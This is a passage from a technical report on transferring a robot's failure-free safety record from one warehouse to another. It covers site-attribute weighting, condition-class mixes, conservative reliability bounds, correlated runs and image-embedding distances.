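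Adjusting the weights doesn't easily fix this. If friction has weight w, the other nine attributes share the remaining 1 − w, and every mismatch counts as a full difference, then the distance from A to B is w and the distance from A to C is 1 − w. B looks closer to A than C does whenever friction has less than half of the total weight. An expert who correctly judged friction to be the most important attribute and gave it a weight of 0.4, four times an equal share, would still choose B.

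A weighted sum lets nine matches make up for one mismatch. MiR's limits avoid this error, because a floor with a friction of 0.15 fails the limit however good the rest of the building is. But a limit works only if someone knew in advance that the attribute was critical, and it doesn't measure how alike two acceptable sites are.

Ideally, each weight would reflect how much the attribute changes the failure rate, as estimated from many sites. The owner's record cannot provide this estimate because it covers one site and contains no hazardous failures. The weights therefore have to come from expert judgement or experiments elsewhere.

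### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct experiment changes one attribute and keeps the rest fixed. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this with a real robot arm in *RoboSnap*, a paper mainly about turning a photograph into a simulated scene for generating training data. To test the method, they trained the policy π0.5 on ten tasks in two ways, once with only real demonstrations and once with a mixture of real and simulated ones. They then changed six things one at a time and ran each policy 30 times per task.

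| What changed | Success, real training data only | Success, real and simulated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Background objects | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Lighting | 26.3% | 37.3% |
| Table texture | 25.7% | 35.0% |
| Object position (up to 10 cm) | 16.7% | 33.0% |
| Camera position | 13.3% | 31.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 5.7% | 23.3% |

Each figure is an average over 300 runs, so the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points from chance alone. The effect of background objects is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of lighting is borderline. Moving the camera or the arm's starting position has a much larger effect. An installer chooses both positions, so a survey of the building would not reveal them.

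Lighting may affect failures less than people expect because cameras compensate for it. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) ran four policies on a cheap arm that picked up a ball and put it in a basket. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 runs at about 520 lux and, the next day, in 19 of 40 runs at about 45 lux. Images from the front camera were only 3% darker on the second day, and those from the wrist camera were 19% darker, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. Cowling did not test this explanation by repeating the runs with the exposure locked. With 80 runs, the 95% interval for the change in success rate is wide, from 23 percentage points worse to 19 points better.

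A weighted distance based on lux would rate these two rooms as far apart, though the policies received similar images in both. It could also rate sites as closer than they are. The brighter room had the same light level as the training recordings, but its front-camera images were 47% more saturated than the training images, while the dark room's front-camera images closely matched them.

Simulated benchmarks give conflicting results on lighting. *RoboLab* (2026) reports success rates of 90% to 100% under changes of shadow, colour temperature and a 500-fold range of intensity. Success fell by less than 5% when the table's texture changed, but the position of the wrist camera was critical. Cowling cites another simulated benchmark that ranks lighting among the most damaging changes, and suggests that simulators may exaggerate its effect because they alter the image directly, with no camera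 to compensate. That does not explain why the effect was mild in *RoboLab*, which is also a simulation. The benchmarks tested different policies under different ranges of light, so neither result shows how much weight lighting should get in general.

### Floors and people

For mobile robots, the evidence on floors covers movement but not failures. Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, drove a 40 kg wheeled robot back and forth on five surfaces, reversing at full speed every two seconds. On carpet, the body changed direction 0.03 seconds after the wheels did. The delay was about 0.2 seconds on concrete and about 0.5 seconds on concrete covered with body wash and baby oil. During that time, the wheels turn one way while the robot slides the other. This sliding makes a late stop in front of a person more likely, but the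 study did not count late stops.

Friction values from two sites are comparable only if they came from the same instrument, because friction depends on both surfaces in contact. In the study, a sled dragged over the surfaces gave coefficients of 0.15 for the soapy floor, 0.39 for concrete, 0.42 for melamine board, 0.50 for vinyl and 0.85 for carpet. None of these is within MiR's range of 0.60 to 0.80, yet MiR's robots presumably work on concrete. MiR's range applies to its own drive wheels, not to a test sled. Komarraju and colleagues add that friction is rarely known before a robot arrives, and that it changes with cleaning and contamination.

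The evidence on human traffic comes almost entirely from simulation. Wolfram, Roth and colleagues (*SNAP*, 2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot that walks through crowds, and tested it on 500 runs per setting in a simulated area of 30 by 30 metres. When the number of pedestrians rose from 10 to 16, the success rate fell from 82% to 73%. With 13 pedestrians, the success rate fell from 84% to 45% when their walking speed rose from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s.

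People's speed affects how often the robot fails because the robot sees only a short distance. Its map covers 5 by 5 metres around its own centre, and the robot is about 1.5 metres long, so a person approaching head-on first appears about 1.75 metres from its nose. If the robot stands still, it has 3.5 seconds to react to someone moving at 0.5 m/s and 1.3 seconds at 1.3 m/s, an ordinary walking pace. On a checklist that records only the number of people, a showroom full of strolling visitors would look the same as an equally crowded loading bay at shift change. The failure figures also include timeouts and steps onto forbidden ground, so they mix hazardous failures with task failures.

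Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, counted collisions separately. Their simulated service robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre room in which people walked from one side to the other and back. Over 30,000 runs, the rate of collisions with pedestrians was 4.5% with five people and 17.4% with ten, almost four times as high. The robot ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% of runs at every crowd size. Malmir and colleagues penalised timeouts and collisions equally in training, and they acknowledge that this reduces safety. A policy trained with a larger penalty for collisions would probably wait longer and hit fewer people, and crowd size would then mainly affect task failures.

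In a third simulation, *EvoPlan* (2026), the robot had no collisions at about one person per 120 square metres. Collisions appeared above roughly twice that density, but they did not rise steadily with the number of people because they also depended on the routes people took. A threshold like this can't be applied to another robot. Malmir and colleagues' sparsest crowd was already several times denser.

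Trials among real crowds are too short to check these numbers. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes 20 crossings of a busy science museum on a holiday, often among about ten people, with no collisions. A robot that hit someone in 17.4% of runs would have a 2% chance of 20 crossings without a collision, but one that hit someone in 4.5% of runs would have a 40% chance. The trial therefore can't rule out a rate like 4.5%.

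None of these experiments varied wireless coverage or staff training. An owner who puts weights on those two attributes is relying on judgement alone.

### Attributes that interact

A weighted distance adds up the differences one attribute at a time. That is correct only if the effect of each attribute is the same whatever the values of the others. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, provides a clear counterexample from simulation. A scripted controller, which follows fixed rules and does not learn, made a Franka arm pick up and place objects in 20,000 runs that varied eight parameters, including the object's mass m (in kilograms) and its coefficient of friction μ. This is friction at the gripper, not on the floor. Kim fitted the chance of success p with

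$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.469+3.691\,\mu-0.419\,m-1.400\,\mu m$$

The last term, the interaction, has a negative coefficient, so extra friction helps less when the object is heavier. For a 100-gram object, increasing the friction from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the predicted success rate from 48% to 79%. For a 1.5 kg object, the same change raises it only from 19% to 30%. The same weighting of friction therefore doesn't suit both a warehouse of light parcels and a warehouse of heavy ones.

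Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419\,m}{3.691-1.400\,m}$$

The friction needed is 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for 1 kg, which does not follow from the fitted coefficients.) At 2 kg the formula gives 2.6, more than twice the friction of any surface Kim tested.

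Friction also changed the kind of failure. With slippery objects, the robot most often failed by running out of time. Above a friction of about 0.77, the most common failure was a collision with another object, which made up 43% of failures. That is a share of failures, so collisions may not have become more frequent per run. Still, the change is a reason not to use weights derived from success rates for hazards.

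Site attributes can interact to cause failures. In a warehouse, a slippery floor injures nobody if no one walks there, and a robot on a dry floor may be able to stop for a crowd. The danger comes from having both a slippery floor and a crowd, and an experiment that starts with a dry, empty site and changes one attribute at a time never tests that combination. With ten yes-or-no attributes, such an experiment tests 11 of the 1,024 possible sites: the starting site and one for each changed attribute. Wolfram and colleagues, for example, varied crowd size only with people walking at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, so the effect of a larger crowd at normal walking speed is unknown.

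Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, rejected single-factor tests because, they argue, real-world performance depends on many factors that vary together. They tested their robot in new places with new objects, letting lighting, background and clutter change all at once. This captures the interactions, but an owner can't learn from such a test which attribute caused a failure.

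### Attributes nobody recorded

Leaving an attribute off the list in effect gives it a weight of zero. Cowling's experiment nearly went wrong this way. Laboratories often record the room's light level in lux, but the policies responded to images, which depended on camera settings that people seldom write down. Cowling warns that these settings can reset without notice when someone reconnects a camera. Sites A and B could therefore have the same camera model on the same mount and still produce different images because a technician unplugged and reconnected the camera at one of them.

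People can also create differences without noticing. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents taught themselves tasks on a real two-armed robot by writing, testing and revising control programs. The agents reset the scene themselves between attempts, and practice normally ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark. Human operators then set up ten new scenes for each task. Only one of the six programs succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in just four.

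The robot, table and objects were the same in practice as in the test. But in one task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice scenes required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes that the operator set up. Someone comparing practice and test with a checklist of the room would have found a perfect match. In a warehouse, a similar difference might be how neatly the night shift stacks the totes.

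Sometimes so many features change between sites that nobody can tell which ones caused the failures. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a policy from the chipmaker NVIDIA, until it succeeded in 97.65% of runs on a household benchmark in one simulator, then ran it on 68 industrial scenes in another simulator. It failed all 68, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68. Kim blames differences in rendering, simulated physics, objects and camera placement, but these all changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. It does show that a learned policy can fail completely in a new setting even when a person would describe the job there in the same words, "pick up the object and put it there".

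The list also goes out of date. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* notes that a vehicle's operating conditions can change over time. A comparison of two warehouses describes them as they were when someone inspected them, and a new cleaning contractor at B could change the floor's friction within a week.

### Weights that belong to one policy

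Even a complete list of site features with well-chosen weights may work for only one policy. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of policy that their agents produced for the same simulated household tasks. One was an ordinary program that locates an object in the camera image, calculates its position and moves the gripper there. The other was a learned policy, trained on successful runs of such programs. On the original tasks, each succeeded in about 94% of runs.

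The researchers then introduced hidden hardware faults, such as a miscalibrated arm or worn gripper pads. When the fault left the main camera in place, the programs still succeeded in 90% of runs, because they located the object again before each move and corrected the error. When the fault moved the camera, their success rate fell to 9%, because they converted pixels into positions using the camera's old location. The learned policy still had a 69% success rate when the camera moved. A checklist for the programs should therefore put most of its weight on the camera's position, but the same weights would make the learned policy look far more fragile than it is.

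Larger changes also affected the two kinds of policy differently. The table gives average success rates for the policies that Claude Opus 5, one of the language models, produced in simulation.

| What the robot faced | Program | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks, new starting positions | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Same tasks, changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks, same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
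| New tasks, new simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

Success fell as test conditions became less like those in practice, but the drops varied in size. Moving to a new simulator lowered the programs' success by less than 5 points beyond the drop from new tasks, and the learned policy's by 33. For the last two rows, the agents had explored the new scenes before the test, so unadapted policies might have done worse.

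The training data alone can change how much each site feature matters. In *RoboSnap*, moving the camera reduced π0.5's successes by 59% after training on real demonstrations and by 24% after training on the mixture. Both versions had the same design and ran on the same robot. The six changes ranked in the same order of effect for both, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank features. But the sizes of the effects differed, and a similarity score depends on those sizes.

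Hardware also matters. Kim reports that a suction gripper never dropped an object, and attributes this to suction being insensitive to friction. However, Kim never varied friction in the suction runs, so they provide no evidence for giving friction a low weight.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest why weights shift with training. They trained policies for tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, using demonstrations from up to 32 places, and tested them in eight places that the policies had never seen. They scored each run on its separate steps, with 1 as a perfect score, and found that the shortfall from 1 follows a power law. For the mouse task, with x pairs of a training place and an object, it is

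$$y = 1.263\,x^{-0.683}$$

Each doubling of x therefore cuts the shortfall by 38%. Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping after about 50 per pair. A policy trained in more places is less sensitive to differences in a new place. In the distance formula, training in more places shrinks many of the weights at once, so the same two warehouses are effectively closer together for a widely trained policy than for a narrowly trained one.

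After training in 32 places, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of runs on four tasks. The standard deviation of success rates between the eight new places was 10 to 19 points, depending on the task. But each place had only five runs per task, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 11 to 15 points. The places' true failure rates may therefore have differed very little, or by several points.

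The formula is less encouraging for rare failures. Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs of places and objects. By the same formula, a score of 0.999 would take about 35,000, roughly a thousand times the largest number in the experiment. The shortfall from a perfect score measures clumsiness, not danger, and no one has shown that hazardous failures follow the same curve. Until then, an owner whose robot has trained in many buildings has a reason to expect similar task failure rates at A and B, but still needs separate evidence about people and floors.

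## What follows when two sites have the same conditions in different proportions?

After choosing the attributes that matter, the owner sorts the source site's record by them. Suppose warehouse A's 3,000 clean runs consist of 2,400 on a dry floor in a quiet aisle, 540 on a dry floor in a crowded aisle, and 60 on a wet floor. At warehouse B, 60% of crossings would be dry and quiet, 30% dry and crowded, and 10% wet. The robot has already run in all these conditions, but at B it would run in the harder ones more often. Engineers call a site's mix of conditions its *operational profile*.

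### When the class failure rates are known

If we know the failure rate in each condition class, and it is the same at both sites, the weighted average introduced earlier gives B's overall rate. Suppose the robot fails to finish 1% of dry and quiet crossings, 5% of crowded ones and 10% of wet ones. Its task failure rate is then 1.9% at A and 3.1% at B, only because the sites have these conditions in different proportions.

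*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) makes the same point with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at about 3 to 4, which gives an accuracy of 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting the results to match that ratio.

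Reweighting measured rates doesn't work for hazardous failures. A recorded none, so the measured rate is zero in every class and the weighted average is zero for any mix. The owner needs an upper confidence bound on B's rate instead.

### The worst case behind a clean record

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) solved this problem in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Their classes are types of plant incident, which testers may simulate in different proportions from those the plant will meet. The same steps apply to warehouses.

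If runs are independent, the probability of A's clean record is the product of (1 − q_c)^{n_c} over the classes, where q_c is the hazardous failure rate in class c and n_c is the number of A's runs in that class. Many combinations of class rates could have produced such a record. For 95% confidence, the owner keeps every combination that gives the record a probability of at least 0.05 and finds the one that is worst for B.

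An approximation makes the search easy. Replacing (1 − q_c)^{n_c} with e^{−n_c q_c} and taking logarithms turns the condition into

$$\sum_c n_c\,q_c \le \ln 20 \approx 3$$

Each term is the number of failures we would expect among A's runs in that class, so the class rates can take any values for which the expected total at A is three or fewer. The approximation is cautious because it keeps some combinations of rates that the exact calculation would reject.

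B's worst case depends on which of A's runs those three expected failures fall in. One expected failure among A's 60 wet runs means a wet failure rate of 1 in 60, which adds 1 in 600 to B's overall rate because 10% of B's runs are wet. One among the crowded runs adds only 1 in 1,800, and one among the dry and quiet runs adds 1 in 4,000. The worst case therefore puts all three in the wet class, which has the fewest runs at A relative to its share at B. B's bound is then 3 in 600, or 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 1,000 at A.

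In general, with N runs in total and m_A(c) and m_B(c) for the shares of class c at the two sites, the bound is

$$r_B \le S\cdot\frac{\ln 20}{N},\qquad S=\max_c\frac{m_B(c)}{m_A(c)}$$

The scale factor S is the largest ratio of a class's share at the new site to its share in the record. It doesn't depend on the confidence level. Here it is 5:

| Condition class | A's runs | Share at A | Share at B | Ratio of B's share to A's | A's runs that count at B |
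|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and quiet | 2,400 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 360 |
| Dry and crowded | 540 | 18% | 30% | 1.67 | 180 |
| Wet | 60 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 60 |
| All | 3,000 | 100% | 100% | | 600 |

As the last column shows, A's record counts as N/S runs at B, here 600, divided among the classes in B's proportions. These include all 60 wet runs and only as many of the others as fit B's mix. Miller and colleagues suggested discarding surplus tests in this way in 1992, and Bishop and Povyakalo later supplied the formal justification. The simple method of counting a fraction of A's runs did not specify the fraction, but the mix sets it at 1/S, here one fifth. Adding 300 clean runs at B with B's usual mix would bring the total to 900 and the bound to 1 in 300.

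A failure rate of 1 in 20 on wet floors would fit everything the owner has seen. If the robot never failed elsewhere, its overall failure rate would be exactly 1 in 1,000 at A and 1 in 200 at B. The calculation shows that 60 wet-floor runs without a failure are too few to rule out this rate, but it is not evidence that wet floors are this dangerous.

A more lenient formula can set the bound too low, even if it looks just as reasonable. Ehrenberger's 2013 formula replaces S/N with the sum of m_B(c)²/n_c over the classes, which gives a bound of about 1 in 690 for B. In effect, it divides the three expected failures among the classes according to their shares at B, whereas the worst case puts them all in one class. A robot that fails on 1 in 25 wet crossings and never otherwise would still produce A's clean record about 9% of the time, and its failure rate at B would be 1 in 250, well above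 Ehrenberger's bound.

### Extra runs in the weak classes

To restore the original bound of 1 in 1,000, every class needs as many runs as it would have had if A's 3,000 runs had followed B's mix: 1,800 dry and quiet, 900 crowded and 300 wet. A already has more than enough dry and quiet runs, so it needs 360 more clean crowded runs and 240 more clean wet runs.

If the owner can't do all 600 runs, the wet runs should come first, because 120 of them lower the bound from 1 in 200 to 1 in 600. After that, the evidence for the wet and crowded classes is equally weak, and both need more runs.

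Only 2% of A's crossings are wet, so collecting 240 wet ones in ordinary service would take 12,000 crossings, or four months at 100 a day. At B, reaching a bound of 1 in 1,000 in ordinary service would take 2,400 clean runs on top of the 600 carried over. Engineers could collect wet runs much faster by wetting an aisle on purpose, provided the staged puddles resemble the real ones.

Rare conditions cause the largest jumps in the bound. Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, one with only six tests (0.2%). If that class rises to 10.2% of demands in operation, S is 51. The bound grows from about 0.001 to 0.051 by their formula and to 0.040 by exact calculation, about 40 times the original. The formula overestimates the bound because its approximation is loose for a class with six tests.

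They also show that a tester can guard against this with relatively few extra tests. Adding 300 tests to the rare class, 10% more in total, limits the bound's growth to a factor of 2.3 if any one class gains ten percentage points. The bound can still grow because another class, with 234 tests, is now the weakest. Adding 300 tests to all five classes preserves the original bound whichever class gains the ten points. A warehouse owner who expects to move the robot again could do the same at A by collecting extra runs in rare conditions before knowing where the robot will go.

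The example also shows why a general distance between two mixes can't replace S. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares, as one measure of how well test scenarios represent a vehicle's real conditions. This distance is 0.20 between A and B, but 0.10 between the two mixes in Bishop and Povyakalo's example, where S is ten times larger. A rise from 0.2% to 10.2% adds as much to the distance as a rise from 40% to 50%, although the first leaves the owner with almost no relevant evidence.

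### A condition that A never had

If 1% of B's crossings go over a loading ramp and A has no ramp, the robot could have a clean record at A and still fail on every ramp crossing at B. In the worst case, those failures add 1% to the 0.5% from wet floors. The upper bound on B's failure rate is then 1.5%, or about 1 in 67, and no number of further runs at A can bring it below 1%.

Six clean runs on the ramp are enough to exclude failure rates above about 40% there, so the ramp can add at most about 0.4% to B's rate. Even in the worst case, the same three expected failures must be split between the ramp and the wet floors, so the overall bound returns to about 1 in 200. With 30 clean ramp runs, the ramp would no longer prevent a bound of 1 in 1,000. A few supervised crossings of a new feature are therefore much more useful than the same number of ordinary crossings.

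The owner can also change the mix of conditions. Keeping the robot off the ramp removes the problem. If the robot also stops whenever the floor is wet, crowded crossings make up a third of the remaining runs, S falls to 1.85, and the bound is about 1 in 540. That bound depends on the robot, or someone on the shift, reliably noticing a wet floor.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation needs the failure rate in each class to be the same at both sites, which earlier sections called conditional exchangeability. If wet crossings at B could be up to twice as dangerous as wet crossings at A, the ratio for the wet class doubles to 10, the record counts as 300 runs, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. The owner can repeat this for any class, but needs local runs or engineering judgement to estimate how much more dangerous that class could be at B.

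The bounds also hold only if someone noticed and reported every hazardous failure. If A's staff reported only half of them, a clean log limits only the rate of reported failures, and every bound doubles. Failures are much easier to notice in Bishop and Povyakalo's setting, because a simulated plant incident has a known correct response, which is to shut down the reactor. In a warehouse, a crossing may look safe only because a picker jumped out of the way.

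Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the ideal log for a monitor that allows or blocks each move a self-driving car plans. For every decision, the log stores the software version, the sensor data and tags for the conditions. Someone then judges whether each decision was right. This is hard when the monitor blocks a move, because analysts must reconstruct from the data what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad also find that when a log records failures without their type, claims based on it can be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tries to allow for the missing detail.

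The owner first needs condition tags for the runs. If A's log holds only a daily count of crossings, nobody can tell how many were wet or calculate S. Weather records and shift rosters might allow a rough estimate, which should err towards too few wet runs.

### Runs that are not independent

The calculation also treats every run as independent. That is plausible for a reactor protection system, because it returns to the same starting state after each shutdown. But a warehouse robot doesn't reset between crossings, so dirt on its sensor cover carries over from one to the next.

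Dependence between runs weakens the evidence most in the rare classes that determine S. A's 60 wet runs may all come from four rainy days. In the extreme case described earlier, where all runs on the same day succeed or fail together, the owner has only four observations on wet floors. Four days without a failure can't exclude a wet failure rate of 53%, so the bound at B rises from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 19. The number of separate occasions when the floor was wet therefore matters as much as the number of crossings.

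Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *More Agents, More Reliable*, when they tested language models that read official web pages and list the hazards of a chemical. They submitted nine substances ten times to each of three models and kept 267 results, so their effective sample is between 9 and 267. For the best model, the upper end of the estimated failure probability was 3.6% when they counted every call as independent and 33.5% when they counted each substance once.

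Failures can cluster for several reasons. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that inputs may enter a region where the software fails and stay there, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Successes can cluster too, and a record without failures doesn't show whether they do. An assessor may even be more confident after seeing some failures than after seeing none, probably because isolated failures suggest that the runs do not all succeed or fail together.

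A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), calculates how a small doubt about independence affects confidence. Its model has two unknowns, the failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, runs are independent and the probability of n clean runs is (1 − x)^n. If λ is 1, every run has the same outcome as the first, so the probability is 1 − x for any n.

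They then consider an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that outcomes are positively correlated, and find the lowest confidence in a target failure rate that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As clean runs accumulate, that confidence rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean record is improbable for a robot that fails occasionally and independently, but remains probable for one whose runs all share the same outcome. Each clean run therefore raises the probability of correlation from its initial 5%.

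This result is a worst case over possible beliefs and assumes the failure rate can't be exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report preliminary signs that allowing for fault-free software brings the confidence much closer to what the ordinary calculation gives. Still, an owner who wants to use a long record should spread the runs over many days and seasons, and count wet days as well as wet runs.

### How finely to sort the runs

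Narrower classes make it more plausible that each class has the same rate at both sites, but they leave fewer runs in each class. "Wet" covers both quiet and crowded aisles, which an engineer would probably not consider equally dangerous. Suppose 50 of A's wet runs were in quiet aisles and 10 in crowded ones, while the shares at B are 6% and 4%. Crowded aisles then make up a sixth of the wet runs at A but two-fifths of wet conditions at B.

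| How the owner sorts the runs | Weakest class | S | Bound at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs together | none | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dry, wet | Wet: 60 runs, 10% at B | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| Dry and quiet, dry and crowded, wet | Wet: 60 runs, 10% at B | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| The same, with wet split by crowding | Wet and crowded: 10 runs, 4% at B | 12 | 1 in 83 |

Splitting a class cannot lower S. The ratio for a class is an average of the ratios for its parts, so at least one part has a ratio as high as the whole. An owner who wants a low bound therefore has a reason to merge classes, so the assessor should ask for the classes and the reasons for them before anyone calculates S.

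Wiesbrock recommends splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly achievable in practice and advises making the classes as fine as possible. That advice suits a tester who can still run more tests in the classes that have few, but not an owner whose record is finished. In the example that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, five conditions with two values each already make 32 classes. Ten such conditions would make 1,024, so 3,000 runs would average fewer than three per class, and many classes would probably be empty. Every empty class adds its whole share at B to the bound, as the ramp did.

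The boundaries between classes are also partly arbitrary. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list dividing continuous quantities into steps among the weaknesses of scenario-based testing for self-driving cars. If "crowded" means at least three people in the aisle, it covers 540 of A's runs. If it means at least five, it might cover 90 of A's runs and 18% of B's crossings, which would raise S to 6. Neither threshold is inherently correct, so the owner should try several and report the resulting range of S.

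A sensible compromise is to split a class only where there is reason to expect different failure rates, for example where a slippery floor is also crowded. Keeping a class merged then means explicitly claiming that its parts are about equally dangerous, and an assessor can dispute that claim.

### When nobody knows the new mix exactly

B's shares are uncertain because they come from a short survey. If someone watches 200 crossings at B and 20 are wet, the true share could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The ratio for wet floors would then be about 7, and the bound about 1 in 140. The 95% statements about the mix and the failure rates hold together with a probability of at least 90%.

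A short survey can also miss a condition altogether. Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for the range of a class's expected share. If a log of M entries contains m in the class, the range is

$$\frac{m}{M+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where s sets how much weight prior beliefs get. The range covers the effect of those beliefs but not the chance variation in the log. With s = 2, a condition that never appeared in 200 crossings has an expected share of anywhere from 0 to 1%. If A never had that condition either, the upper end alone would add a full percentage point to B's bound.

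Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticizes the common practice of estimating a single accident rate per mile. This estimate ignores whether the miles were on an empty motorway or in city rain, so it can be too optimistic. Popov's model instead treats both the accident rate in each condition and the mix of conditions as uncertain, with a probability distribution for each rate and another for the conditions' shares. Popov suggests the model for robots as well as cars, though the examples are artificial.

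In some of Popov's examples, the predicted accident rate is higher after accident-free driving than before it. A change in the expected mix of conditions could cause this. Suppose an assessor expects 2% of runs to be wet and 1 in 100 wet runs to fail, so that wet floors contribute 1 in 5,000 to the overall failure rate. The next 500 runs include 50 wet ones and no failures. The assessor might then lower the estimated wet failure rate to 1 in 150 but raise the expected share of wet runs to nearly 10%, which would increase the contribution of wet floors to about 1 in 1,500.

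The mix can also change after the robot arrives. If wet crossings reach 20% at B in winter, S is 10 and the bound from A's record is 1 in 100. *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) presents a method for web services whose use changes continuously. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring the mix during operation and running more tests when it shifts. The operator can test until the risk bound is back at its old level, run a fixed number of tests where they lower the bound most, or combine the two. A warehouse operator would therefore keep counting wet and crowded crossings after the robot starts work.

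### When the new site looks easier

The scale factor is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to 100%. Even moving to a warehouse where every aisle is dry and quiet raises the bound from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800, since only 2,400 of A's runs were in those conditions. A record without failures gives no evidence that wet or crowded aisles are more dangerous, though an engineer would expect the robot to be safer in the new warehouse.

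Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, let the assessor add that belief explicitly. In their invented example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will continue there in summer, when adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000. The method considers every set of prior beliefs that fits these statements and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

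After 200 clean summer scenarios, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving helps less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far winter evidence can raise the confidence.

Bishop and Povyakalo's method would give the winter evidence much more weight with the same figures. If adverse and ordinary scenarios were the only two classes, S would be 0.91/0.86, or 1.06, and the 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945. The comparison is rough, because one method gives a bound at a fixed confidence and the other gives the confidence in a fixed bound. But the results differ mainly because Bishop and Povyakalo treat equal class rates as certain, while the 2026 method allows a 10% chance that summer is worse and then assumes the least favourable version of that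 case.

The 90% figure is a judgement. The lower share of adverse scenarios supports it but does not determine it. A warehouse owner who looks only at the conditions that improve could misjudge it. If B's aisles hold fewer people than A's but those people walk faster, B may be more dangerous, because in the simulated crowds described earlier, walking speed affected the robot's success rate more than the number of people did.

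## Do comparisons of sensor data predict whether failure rates agree?

A checklist of attributes and a table of condition classes both depend on someone deciding what to record. Camera images might reduce that dependence. The robot at warehouse A has stored images from its 3,000 runs, and someone could push a cart with the same cameras through warehouse B before the robot runs there. If a computer finds the two sets of images similar, the owner would like to conclude that the failure rates are similar too.

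Researchers have tested parts of this idea on laboratory robot arms, in simulation and, most often, on software that labels photographs. They measured failed tasks and wrong labels, not hazardous failures.

### From images to clouds of points

A neural network can turn an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that serve as the coordinates of a point. A well-trained network places images with similar content near each other, so two photographs of a wet aisle from different angles end up close together even though few of their pixels match. Images from site A form one cloud of points and images from site B form another, and there are several ways to measure the distance between the clouds.

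*Nearest-neighbour cosine distance* works on one image at a time. The cosine distance between two embeddings x and y depends on the angle between them:

$$d(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The distance between two images is 0 when their vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. For each image from B, the computer finds the closest image from A and records the distance. A large distance means that A's record contains nothing much like the image from B.

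The *Fréchet distance* gives one number for a pair of sites by comparing the centres and spreads of the two clouds. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) gives the formula, where μ is a cloud's centre and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction:

$$\mathrm{FD}(A,B)=\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A+\Sigma_B-2\left(\Sigma_B^{1/2}\Sigma_A\Sigma_B^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

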